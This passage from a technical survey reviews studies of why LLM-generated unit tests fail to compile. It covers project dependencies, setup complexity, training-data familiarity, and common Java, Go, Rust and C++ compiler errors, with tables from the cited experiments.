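Ouédraogo and colleagues planned 216,300 requests to the language models, each of which should have produced one test file, and they describe this total as the number of generated tests. According to their counts for each model and dataset, about 190,600 requests (88%) produced any test code. GPT-3.5 produced code for 84.4% of its requests on SF110, 84.7% on Defects4J and 99.6% on the newer classes. These percentages measure a step before compilation, and a missing file would reduce the number of usable tests even if every other file compiled.

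The researchers report that up to 86% of test files failed to compile, even though every class was short enough to fit in the prompt. The rate was probably this high partly because each file had tests for every method of a class, which leaves more places for an error than tests for one method.

EvoSuite, which does not use a language model, can also fail on real projects. It produced a test file in every run on SF110 but in only 77.6% of runs on Defects4J. It produced none for two Defects4J projects, Closure and Mockito.

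Size limits like these probably make the published rates higher than they would be for a whole project, because long classes tend to have more dependencies. Le Quang and colleagues excluded functions with fewer than ten lines, which may have the opposite effect, because real projects contain many short functions and some of those are easy to test.

### Familiarity with public code

HumanEval is public and widely used, so its problems and solutions may appear many times in models' training data. If typical project code appears there less often, part of the gap in compilation rates between small programs and real projects would come from that difference rather than from difficulty.

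Le Quang and colleagues looked for signs of this by measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity can be a sign that the model saw the text, or something very similar, in training.

With two openly available models, Yi-Coder 9B and Codestral 22B, perplexity was between 2.0 and 3.1 on HumanEval and McEval. On the existing tests in the XREPOTEST repositories, it was between 3.5 and 6.1 for Go, Rust, PHP and Julia and between 27 and 33 for Ruby. The small programs were thus more predictable, possibly because they appeared more often in the models' training data. But short, simple programs would also be easier to predict if the models had never been trained on them.

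Perplexity does not seem closely related to compilation rate. Both models had lower perplexity on the Go tests than on the Rust tests, yet three of the four models in the XREPOTEST table above had a much lower compilation rate on Go.

Within XREPOTEST, pass rates were highest for repositories of algorithms and data structures. Le Quang and colleagues suggest that these problems are familiar to models from other benchmarks. Another possible explanation is that a sorting function usually needs only a list, while a function in a web framework may need a server, a request and a configuration.

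*Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* more directly compares scores on PLT, a set of Python functions whose tests had leaked into public data, and ULT, a set whose tests had not. Models scored higher on PLT, which suggests that familiarity with the tests helps. The scores are Pass@1, the share of generated tests that are correct, so they are weak evidence about compilation.

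### SAP HANA and LevelDB

Private code gives another way to test the effect of familiarity. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Unit Tests* (Bekmyradov, 2026) compared two C++ database programs. SAP HANA is a commercial system of about 40 million lines whose source code is not public. LevelDB is a small open-source library from Google, which models have probably seen along with its tests.

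The experiment used four models from 2025. For each source file, a model wrote a new test file. If the test file failed to compile, the model received the error messages and could try again, up to ten times. Every prompt included the first 50 lines of an existing test file as an example. The table shows the share of test files that compiled for 126 source files from one part of SAP HANA.

| Model | First attempt | After repair |
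|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5, with header files | 33.3% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.7% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0% | 29.4% |

Header files declare the classes and functions that other C++ files can use. Including them raised GPT-5's compilation rate but made little difference for the other models.

Three of the four models have first-attempt rates below 10%, similar to the rates of much older models on SF110 before the fixes. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the language, prompts and projects differ. Still, the table shows that low first-attempt rates still occurred with the models of 2023.

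On LevelDB, almost all models reached compilation rates close to 100% within a few rounds of repair. The difference between LevelDB and SAP HANA is clearest in a second task, in which Bekmyradov removed nearly all the tests from existing test files and asked the models to extend what was left. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 13.8% on SAP HANA after ten rounds. None of its LevelDB files compiled at first, but it repaired 70% of them in the first round and soon reached 100%.

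Bekmyradov concludes that the models remembered LevelDB and could therefore correct their mistakes quickly. If so, familiarity mainly helped them repair tests. Almost all the models had trouble writing tests that compiled on the first attempt in both projects, so the experiment gives little evidence that models immediately write compilable tests for code they have seen.

The mutation scores of the LevelDB tests are weaker evidence of memorization than they seem. With only the source files in the prompt, the tests of all four models scored 100%, while the comparable human-written tests scored 52.8%. But Qwen3-Coder's tests executed only 63.5% of the lines, so every fault counted in their score must have been in those lines. This makes a perfect score easier to reach, even without any memory of the original tests.

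LevelDB is also smaller, with about 21,000 lines of code compared with about 71,000 in the selected part of SAP HANA, which depends on other parts of a far larger system. LevelDB's 37 source files use 44 different header files, while the 126 SAP HANA source files use 276. Tests for LevelDB might therefore be easier to repair even for a model that had never seen either project, because there are fewer declarations to get right.

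## Which kinds of complexity make compilation fail

Most of the evidence links compilation failures in generated tests to the setup a method needs before a test can call it and to its dependencies on classes in other files. Branching mainly affects how much of the code the tests execute. Researchers often blame "complexity" when tests fail to compile in real projects, and they use the word for all of these as well as for project size. Chu and colleagues list project dependencies and complex control flow as separate difficulties.

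### Four kinds of complexity

The divisor and invoice methods from the first section show how much these measures can differ. The table assumes that `totalWithTax` is a single multiplication.

| Kind | What it counts | `greatestCommonDivisor` | `totalWithTax` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | Decision points in the focal method, plus one | 2 | 1 |
| Setup | Work needed before the focal method can run | Two integers | Five new objects and three other calls |
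| Dependencies on other files | Other project classes that the test uses | 0 | 9 |
| Project size | Lines or files in the whole project | Any | Any |

The first row is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code. The divisor method has one decision point, its loop condition, so its cyclomatic complexity is 2. By this measure it is more complex than `totalWithTax`, although its test is much easier to write.

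The setup a test needs and its dependencies on project code can also vary independently. Testing a method that takes a deeply nested list of numbers requires setup but no project classes. If a static method takes one value of the project type `Region`, its test depends on another file but needs almost no setup.

In real code, the four kinds of complexity tend to increase together. A 200-line method usually has more branches than a three-line one, and it often has more parameters and uses more types. A study that measures only one kind can therefore include the effects of the others in its results.

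### Setup before the call

Before building their tool Seed&Steer, Zhou and colleagues studied how setup affects compilation in Java. They used ChatTester, which has a model describe the focal method, write a test, and correct it using compiler errors, so the rates below are measured after repair. The researchers do not name the model used in this preliminary study, but their main experiment ran ChatTester with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o.

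They measured initialization complexity with four counts:

- *V*, the number of variables declared
- *O*, the number of objects created
- *M*, the number of method calls before the call to the focal method
- *P*, the number of parameters

They rescaled each count so that the smallest value in the data became 0 and the largest became 1. The score is a weighted sum of the rescaled counts:

initialization complexity = 0.1 × *V* + 0.1 × *O* + 0.4 × *M* + 0.4 × *P*

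The invoice test, for example, declares four variables before calling `totalWithTax`, creates five objects with `new`, and makes three other calls: `customers.add`, `TaxTable.of` and `Money.euros`. The focal method has two parameters. Suppose that each count in the data ranges from zero to the maximum given in the table.

| Count | Invoice test | Largest value | Rescaled | Weight | Contribution |
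|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Objects | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Earlier calls | 3 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Parameters | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The sum is 0.29, or 2.9 on the ten-point scale Zhou and colleagues used for their results. The divisor test, with two variables and two parameters, would score 1.2.

The score is a rough measure of difficulty. With the same largest values, a method that takes eight integers would score at least 4.0, more than the invoice method, even if its test needed no project classes.

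Zhou and colleagues grouped the scores into ten bins. In the 1–2 bin, 86.58% of the tests compiled, compared with 10.72% in the 9–10 bin.

The researchers chose the weights after seeing the compilation results, giving earlier calls and parameters four times the weight of the other two counts because their negative correlations with compilation were stronger. A score built this way usually fits the data behind it better than new data, and the researchers don't describe testing it on other projects. This choice may have made the trend steeper, but it could hardly have produced a drop from 87% to 11% if none of the four counts were related to compilation.

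It is also unclear which code the researchers counted. The number of parameters comes from the method itself, but the other three counts depend on the code that calls it. If the researchers counted working tests or calls elsewhere in the project, the score measures how hard the method is to call. If they counted the model's own tests, the score partly measures test length, and longer tests have more places for an error whatever the method requires.

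The lowest rate also comes from unusual methods, since a score of 9 or more requires rescaled values of at least 0.75 for both earlier calls and parameters. Across the 8,192 methods in the main experiment, ChatTester's compilation rate was 85.88% with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 87.21% with GPT-4o. About 70% of those methods came from one charting library, JFreeChart, so the pattern may differ in other kinds of software.

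The main experiment gives better evidence that setup causes failures, because it varied the information given to the model. Adding examples of working calls to the focal method raised ChatTester's compilation rate by about 10 percentage points with either model, while adding descriptions of the method's branches changed it by about 2 points in either direction.

### Branching inside the method

Zhou and colleagues also measured the cyclomatic complexity of each focal method, which was between 1 and 3 for about 85% of the methods. Line and branch coverage typically fell below 50% for methods with a complexity between 4 and 10.

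The researchers conclude that setup mainly affects compilation and branching mainly affects coverage. However, their preliminary study examined only how setup related to compilation and how branching related to coverage. To separate the two effects, they would also have needed to examine how branching related to compilation among methods that need similar setup. Some of the lost coverage may come from compilation failures, since a test that does not compile covers no code.

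In 2025, Cabral, Arruda and colleagues compared branching with compilation directly in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Unit Tests with Mutation Testing*. They chose six Java classes from Defects4J and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 to write five test suites for each. The models saw no compiler output. The table shows how many of the five suites compiled.

| Class | Cyclomatic complexity | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 |
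|---|---|---|---|
| `Primes` | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| `Hex` | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| `BinaryCodec` | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| `CharRange` | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| `Range` | 57 | 5 | 5 |
| `Fraction` | 77 | 5 | 5 |

Overall, 80% of GPT-4o's suites compiled, compared with 50% of DeepSeek V3's. Cabral and colleagues give 63.33% for GPT-4o once in the text, but their table and conclusion support 80%.

Spearman's rank correlation between cyclomatic complexity and compilation rate was 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.29 for DeepSeek V3. This measure runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean that two quantities tend to rise together. Suites for the more complex classes therefore compiled slightly more often, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

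With only six classes, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this study could easily miss a fairly strong relationship. A single class can also change the result. Without `Primes`, the correlations would be 0.78 and 0.87.

Writing five suites for each class did not help much. In 11 of the 12 combinations of class and model, either all five suites compiled or none did. This suggests that some feature of the class caused the same error every time. Cabral and colleagues suspect restricted access to constants and incompatible type conversions, but they did not test this explanation.

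The six classes also come from general-purpose libraries for mathematics, text and encoding, so the study provides little evidence about business applications with many connected classes. The complexity figures are totals for whole classes, so a class can have a high figure just by having many simple methods.

Shi and colleagues used a much larger sample of 895 Java functions that compile outside their projects. All were in the top 5% by cyclomatic complexity or by cognitive complexity, a related measure that also accounts for how deeply branches are nested. The median function had 35 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 10.

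The researchers kept a function only if it compiled on its own and ran with three different calls. This filter removed most of the difficulty that comes from setup, other files or project size, but it also excluded functions that depend heavily on their projects.

Of the test files that the four models wrote for these functions, 10.0% did not compile. The rate was 13.4% without Panta, which had no recorded compilation failures but wrote many placeholders. The models also differed greatly. Shi and colleagues excluded files from their later analysis if they did not compile, failed when they ran, or were placeholders or unclassified. Qwen3-Coder-30B produced 59% of the excluded files, while only 480 of GPT-5.4's 3,580 files were excluded, so at least 86.6% of GPT-5.4's files compiled.

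Even if tests for simple functions always compiled, branching could have lowered the average compilation rate in these results by at most 10 percentage points, or 13 without Panta. By contrast, Bekmyradov found first-attempt failure rates of 67% to 96% on SAP HANA, though with C++ code and models from 2025.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B write tests for 700 simple functions with a median length of three lines. They compared these with the complex functions only on how thoroughly the tests checked the code. They did not report a compilation rate for the simple functions, which could have allowed a more direct measurement of the effect of branching.

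### Dependencies on other files

In *Test Wars*, Abdullin, Derakhshanfar and Panichella (2025) examined several kinds of complexity in the same experiment. They used the TestSpark tool to have GPT-4o write tests for the classes involved in 136 bugs from 24 open-source Java projects, repeating each run ten times. The prompt contained the class's source code, the signatures of methods the test could use, and information about related types.

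On average, 57.97% of the test methods compiled when the researchers put each one in a separate file. TestSpark can return errors to the model, so this is probably not the rate for first attempts alone.

The researchers also ran EvoSuite and Kex, which finds inputs by solving the conditions along each path through the code. They calculated rank correlations between features of each class and the performance of its tests, mainly their coverage. They measured dependencies by separately counting each class's imports from the same project, Java's standard library, and external libraries.

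Higher cyclomatic complexity correlated with lower coverage to a similar degree for all three tools, although 97.30% of EvoSuite's tests and 99.99% of Kex's compiled. Branching therefore seems to make code harder to cover even when nearly all tests compile.

For GPT-4o, coverage had a strong negative correlation with class length and with the number of imports from the same project. It correlated only weakly with imports from standard and external libraries. This is likely because the model had learned many public libraries from its training data but had to guess how the project's own classes worked. For EvoSuite and Kex, which read compiled code and do not rely on training data, coverage had a strong negative correlation with imports from external libraries.

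Compilation failures probably explain part of these correlations, although the correlations do not measure compilation directly. Abdullin and colleagues examined 32 cases more closely and found that compilation errors often limited GPT-4o's coverage. When all its tests compiled, they could match or exceed the coverage of the other tools.

The import counts also miss some dependencies, because Java classes can use other classes in the same package without importing them. Longer classes tend to have more imports and more branches, so correlations calculated one feature at a time cannot separate the effects of length, imports and branching. The paper calls the link with project dependencies strong in the results but moderate in the discussion.

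Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, instead counted dependencies in the focal method. They describe a method as having complex dependencies if it uses at least three different classes or methods from outside its own class. They chose this threshold because generated tests for such methods often failed to compile in their industrial work. Of the 183 methods they selected from eight private Java projects, 57.38% met this threshold.

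But their own measurements show no general drop in compilation rates on the private projects. They ran five existing test-writing tools with the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the private projects and on four open-source projects from Defects4J. The table shows the share of test methods that compiled. The Defects4J figures are simple averages over the four projects.

| Tool | Private projects | Defects4J |
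|---|---|---|
| ChatTester | 73.0% | 66.2% |
| ChatUniTest | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| HITS | 67.7% | 75.9% |
| TELPA | 78.3% | 76.4% |
| RATester | 80.5% | 79.9% |
| Average | 74.1% | 73.9% |

The Defects4J projects mostly perform calculations and depend little on outside frameworks, so the private projects should have been harder. The tools may have hidden some of this difference. ChatTester, ChatUniTest and HITS return errors to the model for repair, while TELPA and RATester provide information from other files. So the results do not show how often the model would have succeeded in one attempt without this help.

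Chen and colleagues also report much lower average rates for the same tools on the private code, between 51% and 67%. Those averages cover nine models, including small ones that performed badly, so they are not comparable with the Defects4J rates, which come from a single model.

EvoSuite's compilation rate was 98.17% on Defects4J but only 75.80% on the private projects. Part of this difference arose because EvoSuite ran out of time on some highly connected methods without producing a test, and the researchers counted these cases as compilation failures.

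Dependencies can also remain a problem after repair. *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (2026) describes a system that used up to ten rounds of corrections to produce compilable tests for 73 of 76 functions in openSIL, a firmware library written in C. The remaining three typically failed because of deep dependencies or strict build rules, though three cases are too few to show a pattern.

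### Project size

How hard a test is to compile depends on which parts of the project it uses, not on the project's size itself. A method that takes two integers and uses no other classes is as easy to call in a million-line project as in a ten-line one.

Size can still have indirect effects. A large project may contain many classes with similar names, several versions of a method, or special build settings. It is also less likely to fit into a prompt, so someone must choose which files to show the model. The two projects Bekmyradov compared, SAP HANA and LevelDB, differed greatly in size, but also in how many header files they used and how familiar they were to the models. None of these studies varied project size while keeping everything else the same.

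Abdullin and colleagues found a more direct effect of class size. They also tried GPT-4, Llama Medium and Code Llama 70B, which accepted only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Some classes exceeded these limits even when the prompt contained only their source code. Of 1,360 runs with GPT-4, 1,229 failed because the prompt was too long.

All three models had average compilation rates below 7%, mostly because answers were missing rather than because the compiler rejected their tests. GPT-4o accepted 128,000 tokens and largely avoided this problem. A longer input limit lets a model receive the class, but the model may still use the project's other classes incorrectly.

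### How small error rates add up

Setup and dependencies both add project-specific references to a test, such as class names, constructors and method calls. If each of the *n* references in a test independently has a chance *p* of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is *p*ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for the test methods in a file. This chance falls as *n* grows, so tests with more references are less likely to compile.

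The divisor test has about three references: the package, the class, and the method with its parameters. The invoice test has about 20, ten of them types and the rest constructors, methods and a constant. A test with twice as much setup might have 40.

| Chance that each reference is correct | 3 references | 20 references | 40 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94% | 67% | 45% |
| 99% | 97% | 82% | 67% |
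| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% | 96% |

A model that gets 98% of references right would thus look reliable on small exercises, but more than half of its tests with 40 references would fail to compile. Progress can also be harder to see on small exercises. Raising the accuracy from 98% to 99% increases the share of tests that compile by only 3 percentage points for tests with three references, but by 22 points for tests with 40.

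*BreakGuard* (2026) provides some evidence that unresolved references are the main cause of compilation failures in real projects. Qwen3-Coder wrote Java tests with information about the class but without compiler feedback, and 3,851 of its 5,790 test files did not compile. Undefined symbols accounted for 62% of the failures and undefined packages for 22%. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, where the functions were separate from their projects, unresolved symbols accounted for only 30% of compilation failures.

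However, errors tend to cluster, as they do among the methods in a file. If a model invents a class, it will probably also get that class's constructor and methods wrong. Suppose 40 references form four groups of ten, and each group has a 98% chance of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong. The test then compiles 92% of the time, compared with 45% if each reference independently had a 98% chance of being right.

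Accuracy also varies between projects. Suppose a model gets every reference right in tests for familiar projects, which make up half of all tests, and 96% of references right in the other half. The average is still 98%, but about 60% of tests with 40 references would compile.

The results of Zhou and colleagues also suggest that accuracy per reference is not constant. If it were always 98%, the formula would give a compilation rate of 86.58% at about 7 references and 10.72% at about 111. Few tests of a single method would need 111 references, so the model probably also gets a larger share of references wrong when a method is hard to set up.

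Finally, the number of references depends partly on the model, which can write a simpler test. Zhou and colleagues grouped their focal methods by whether the project's code contained a call that could serve as an example. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, ChatTester's compilation rate was 87.23% for methods without such a call and 84.16% for methods with one. They suggest that the model wrote minimal tests for the methods without an example. A test that creates an object and only checks that it exists needs few references, so it can compile easily without exercising the code that is difficult to test.

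## The errors that stop generated tests from compiling

Generated tests most often fail to compile because they use a name that the compiler cannot find. Sometimes the test only lacks an import, which a tool can often add automatically. Other times the model has invented a method or class, and repairing the test requires knowledge of the project. The compiler can give the same message for both errors, so published counts often group them together.

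### The main errors and their messages

The examples below use the divisor and invoice code from the first section. Their comments show shortened messages from the standard Java compiler, and the wording varies slightly between versions.

**Stray text or truncated output.** A model may write an introduction above the code, or reach its length limit in the middle of a test:

```java
@Test
void addsTheRegionalTax() {
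    Money total = service.totalWithTax("C7", Money.euros(100));
// error: reached end of file while parsing
```

After a syntax error, the Java compiler normally stops without checking names and types. Adding missing braces can reveal further errors, so error counts depend on whether the researchers cleaned the files first. Newer models make few syntax errors. In January 2026, *TAM-Eval* found low rates of them in Java, Python and Go tests.

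**Wrong package line.** A test in the wrong package may be unable to find the class it is meant to check:

```java
package billing;    // the tested class is in the package numbers
...
int result = GreatestCommonDivisor.greatestCommonDivisor(12, 18);
// error: cannot find symbol (variable GreatestCommonDivisor)
```

The error message points to the class name, although the mistake is in the package line. A file can also fail to compile because it has more than one package line. In one experiment, Siddiq and colleagues gave the models the signature of the method under test without its body. GPT-3.5-Turbo then repeated the whole tested class above the test, which put a second package line in the middle of the file. Its compilation rate on HumanEval, measured before automatic fixes, fell from 43.1% to 2.5%.

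**Missing import.** The class exists, but the test file does not import it:

```java
List<Invoice> unpaid = service.unpaidInvoices();
// error: cannot find symbol (class List)
```

Adding `import java.util.List;` at the top of the file removes this error.

**Invented method or class.** The name fits the code but has no definition anywhere:

```java
Money total = service.calculateTotal("C7", Money.euros(100));
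// error: cannot find symbol (method calculateTotal(String,Money))
```

If a test imports a class from an invented package, the compiler reports that the package "does not exist". It gives the same message if the package belongs to a real library that the project does not include.

Konstantinou and colleagues found that models sometimes added new classes or interfaces instead of correcting the test, and that these additions were a common cause of compilation errors and test failures. For example, an empty class called `InMemoryCustomerStore` would resolve the missing class name but lack every method the test calls on it.

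**Wrong constructor.** The class exists, but the test passes the wrong arguments when creating an object:

```java
InvoiceService service = new InvoiceService(customers);
// error: constructor InvoiceService in class InvoiceService
//        cannot be applied to given types
```

The constructor also needs a tax table and a log. If the class had several constructors and none matched the call, the compiler would report "no suitable constructor found".

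**Instantiated abstract class.** An abstract class can leave some of its methods for other classes to define. Java does not let a program create an object directly from an abstract class or an interface:

```java
CustomerStore customers = new CustomerStore();
// error: CustomerStore is abstract; cannot be instantiated
```

Models make the same mistake outside tests. *JavaBench* (2024), a benchmark of general Java code, gives an example in which a model tried to instantiate the abstract class `Move` instead of a subclass such as `Down`.

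**Incompatible types.** A value has a different type from the one that the code requires:

```java
List<Integer> expected = new int[] {6, 12, 18};
// error: incompatible types: int[] cannot be converted to List<Integer>
```

Both types hold a series of integers, but Java does not convert one into the other. A related error occurs when several versions of a method fit a call equally well. In JUnit 4, `assertEquals(3, count)` does not compile if `count` is an `Integer` object, because the compiler cannot choose between the version for whole numbers and the version for objects. *MultiFileTest* lists ambiguous references like this among the errors in generated Java tests.

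**Forbidden access.** The code exists, but the test may not use it:

```java
TaxTable taxes = new TaxTable(Region.NORTH, 20);
// error: TaxTable(Region,int) has private access in TaxTable
```

The arguments are correct, but the constructor is private, so the test has to use `TaxTable.of`.

**Misused mocking library.** Mockito, a widely used mocking library for Java, lets a test specify what a mock returns:

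```java
when(customers.add(customer)).thenReturn(true);
// error: 'void' type not allowed here
```

Here `add` returns nothing, so the test cannot give it a return value. Other mocking mistakes compile and cause problems only when the test runs. If a test marks a field with `@Mock` but never activates Mockito, the field stays null and the test usually crashes when it uses the mock. In industrial projects, Chen and colleagues found that small deviations such as mismatched mocking annotations often made a whole test class unusable, even when the tests' logic was plausible.

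### How often each error occurs

Unresolved symbols caused more than 62% of the compilation errors that Siddiq and colleagues found on HumanEval. The next most common errors were incompatible conversions between lists with different element types and from `int[]` to `List<Integer>`. On the SF110 projects, unresolved symbols were again the most common error, followed by attempts to instantiate abstract classes and the use of unsuitable constructors.

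The code under test may explain the difference. HumanEval tests rarely have to create an object, so their mistakes involve lists and arrays, whereas SF110 tests often have to create project objects first. The researchers do not give percentages for SF110, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Whether a method exists can depend on the Java version. The study lists `List.of`, which StarCoder often called with several integers, as an invented method. Java has had this method since version 9, so the researchers probably compiled the tests with an older version.

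*TestBench* (2024) reports similar errors in Java tests written by CodeLlama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. About half of the tests did not compile. The two most common error messages for all three models were "cannot find symbol" and "has private access". The third most common message differed by model and concerned a constructor, an abstract class or a missing package.

Unresolved names also accounted for most compilation failures in the *BreakGuard* experiment on real projects (August 2026). In its best single-shot setting, 33.5% of Qwen3-Coder's Java test files compiled. Undefined symbols accounted for 62% of the failures and undefined packages for 22%.

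The prompt prohibited mocking libraries, which probably made mocking mistakes rarer. A single missing library can produce one "package does not exist" message and a "cannot find symbol" message for each use of its classes. If these shares are based on a count of every message, missing libraries have more weight in them than they would in a count of files.

The pattern of errors looks different for functions packaged outside their projects. The table gives the causes of the 1,437 compilation failures that Shi and colleagues found among 14,320 Java test files written by GPT-5.4 and three other models.

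| Error | Test files | Share of compilation failures |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private code | 446 | 31% |
| Unresolved symbol | 432 | 30% |
| Syntax errors and others | 403 | 28% |
| Incompatible types | 104 | 7% |
| Unhandled exception | 52 | 4% |

The last row covers tests that neither catch nor declare an exception when Java requires it, as with `UnknownCustomerException` in the invoice example.

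Access errors may be common here partly because some of the tested functions were private. A test in another class cannot call a private function directly, even if it uses the correct name and arguments. The models also had fewer project names to get wrong because the functions were isolated.

An error's share of compilation failures can hide large differences in how often it occurs. Unresolved symbols stopped 3% of all test files from compiling in Shi and colleagues' experiment. If the BreakGuard percentages refer to files, undefined symbols stopped about 41% of all its files. The models and prompts also differed, so the code being tested may not explain the whole gap.

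### Failures by language in XREPOTEST

Le Quang and colleagues sorted the test suites of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B into five kinds of failure. The models worked in the benchmark's standard setting, without compiler output. The table, published in August 2026, gives the average percentage of all suites in each category. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions and types that a library or project offers to other code.

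| Category | Rust | Go | Julia | Ruby | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented API | 48.05% | 18.89% | 47.90% | 42.17% | 35.55% |
| Syntax and compilation | 3.94% | 24.98% | 15.55% | 1.68% | 17.23% |
| Types and memory | 11.31% | 13.27% | 9.02% | 4.64% | 4.80% |
| Logic and assertions | 26.42% | 19.97% | 13.94% | 38.42% | 28.95% |
| Test design and mocking | 3.29% | 0.38% | 0.00% | 4.40% | 1.08% |
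| No error | 6.98% | 22.51% | 13.59% | 8.69% | 12.39% |

These categories do not correspond directly to compiler errors. Compilation here checks only syntax for Julia, Ruby and PHP, so all their compilation failures are in the "syntax and compilation" row. The 42.17% of Ruby suites with an invented API all passed the syntax check.

For Rust and Go, a program searched the compiler output for undefined names first, then for type errors, and put the remaining compilation failures in the syntax category. A suite with one undefined name and ten type errors therefore counts as an invented API. A suite that uses a real package without importing it might also count as one, although the written definitions place missing imports under "syntax and compilation".

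A test suite can be counted as using an invented API when the model got only the case of one letter wrong. In a Go test, GPT-5.2 wrote `res.Occurrences` for a field called `occurrences`, and the compiler reported that the type had no field `Occurrences` "but does have occurrences". In Go, a capital first letter makes a name available to other packages, and a lowercase one keeps it private to its own package.

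Mocking mistakes can also count under "syntax and compilation", because the "test design and mocking" category mainly covers suites that pass without running the focal method. For example, in another Go test, GPT-5.2 tried to mock the function `getKey` by assigning a new value to it. Go does not allow this for ordinary functions, and the compiler reported "cannot assign to getKey".

The table gives a rough breakdown of compilation failures in Rust and Go. In Rust, the first three rows add up to 63.3%, which matches the average share of suites from these models that did not compile. Invented APIs make up about 76% of that total. In Go, the three rows add up to 57.1%, including a few type errors that appeared only at run time. Invented APIs make up about a third of that total, and the syntax and compilation category makes up 44%.

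*TAM-Eval* often found unused imports in generated Go tests, along with undefined names and functions. Go does not allow unused imports, so they may explain part of its large syntax category.

Averages can also hide large differences between models. Syntax and compilation errors affected an average of 17.23% of PHP suites across three models, but the rate was 48.14% for GPT-OSS 120B, 2.32% for GPT-5.2 and 1.24% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

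Le Quang and colleagues divided the invented APIs further:

| Share of invented APIs | Rust | Go | Julia | Ruby | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package that does not exist | 77.9% | 23.2% | 32.8% | 76.9% | 88.8% |
| Missing function or type in a real package | 16.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 19.3% | 10.0% |
| Wrong arguments for a real function | 4.5% | 5.5% | 32.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |

In Go, the models usually chose a real package but used something it did not contain. In Rust, most errors concerned the package itself, though some may have been wrong paths to real code in the project. Wrong arguments were most common in Julia, where methods often share a name.

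### Headers in C++ and ownership in Rust

Research on general code shows more of the differences between languages. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified errors in solutions to 1,651 programming-contest problems. These solutions are complete programs, not tests, and do not depend on a larger project. The seven models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could revise a failed program up to twice after feedback.

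The table shows the main types of compilation error as a share of all compilation errors in each language. GPT-4.1-mini categorized the errors, and its labels exactly matched those of human reviewers for 84% to 91% of a sample, depending on the language.

| Error | C++ | C | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import or header | 56.6% | 35.5% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| Incompatible types | 20.3% | 21.9% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
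| Undeclared variable | 6.1% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| Undeclared function | 6.8% | 16.8% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Missing field or method | 3.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Ownership and lifetimes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Traits | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 6.1% |

C and C++ programs must include a header file even for basic input and output. Java imports its most basic classes automatically, and Rust does the same for common types, so models have fewer chances to forget one. In one example, GPT-4.1-mini used the integer type `uint32_t` in C++ without including the header `<cstdint>`:

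```cpp
#include <iostream>
int main() { uint32_t a, b; }
// error: 'uint32_t' was not declared in this scope
```

The same program may compile with another version of the standard library, if its `<iostream>` happens to include `<cstdint>`.

Missing headers caused 93.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 571 C++ compilation errors, but only one of the 102 errors from GPT-OSS 120B, the most recent model in the comparison.

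Ownership errors occur in Rust because each value has a single owner at any time. Passing a value to a function can transfer ownership, after which the caller can no longer use it:

```rust
let items = vec![2, 3];
let total = add_up(items);
assert_eq!(items.len(), 2);
// error: borrow of moved value: `items`
```

Every name here is correct, and so is every type. The test would compile if it passed a copy, `items.clone()`, to `add_up`.

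A trait in Rust describes something that a type can do. The usual assertion, `assert_eq!`, compares two values and prints them if they differ, so their type must have the traits for comparison and printing. If a project's `Invoice` type lacks the printing trait, a test that compares two invoices with `assert_eq!` will not compile, even if the rest of the test is correct.

Missing fields and methods caused only 3% to 5% of the compilation errors in the contest programs. Those programs use the standard library and their own code, so they contain few names that a model could not have seen.

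### Missing imports and invented methods

A program can often repair a missing import without analyzing what the test does. It searches the project and its libraries for the unknown class name and adds the import if there is only one match. The YATE tool of Konstantinou and colleagues uses a similar search. If there are several matches, the program needs more information to choose between them. For example, Java has a `Date` class in both `java.util` and `java.sql`, and the right choice depends on how the test uses it.

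The search finds nothing for an invented method such as `calculateTotal`. A program could replace it with the real method of `InvoiceService` that has the most similar name, but that method may be the wrong one. If the class has both `totalWithTax` and `totalBeforeTax`, with the same parameters and return type, either would let the test compile, but only one returns the result that the test is meant to check.

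Wrong constructors and abstract classes present the same problem, because fixing them depends on which objects the project provides and how to create them. When a test needs an interface or an abstract class, YATE shows the model the code for that interface or class instead of correcting the test on its own.

The two error types are sometimes about equally hard to fix. In the contest programs, Nogueira and colleagues found that 19.6% of missing imports and 15.7% of missing fields and methods remained after feedback. A missing method is easier to correct when it belongs to a public library or to code the model has just written. In a larger project, the method may be defined in a file the model has not seen.

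The 62% figures for unresolved symbols from Siddiq and colleagues and from BreakGuard include both missing imports and invented names, so they do not measure how often the model invented a name.

### Why invented names look plausible

A model predicts names token by token, like the rest of the code. It usually gives the correct name a high probability if the definition is in the prompt or was common in the training data. Otherwise, it uses names that are common in similar code. Researchers call these invented names hallucinations.

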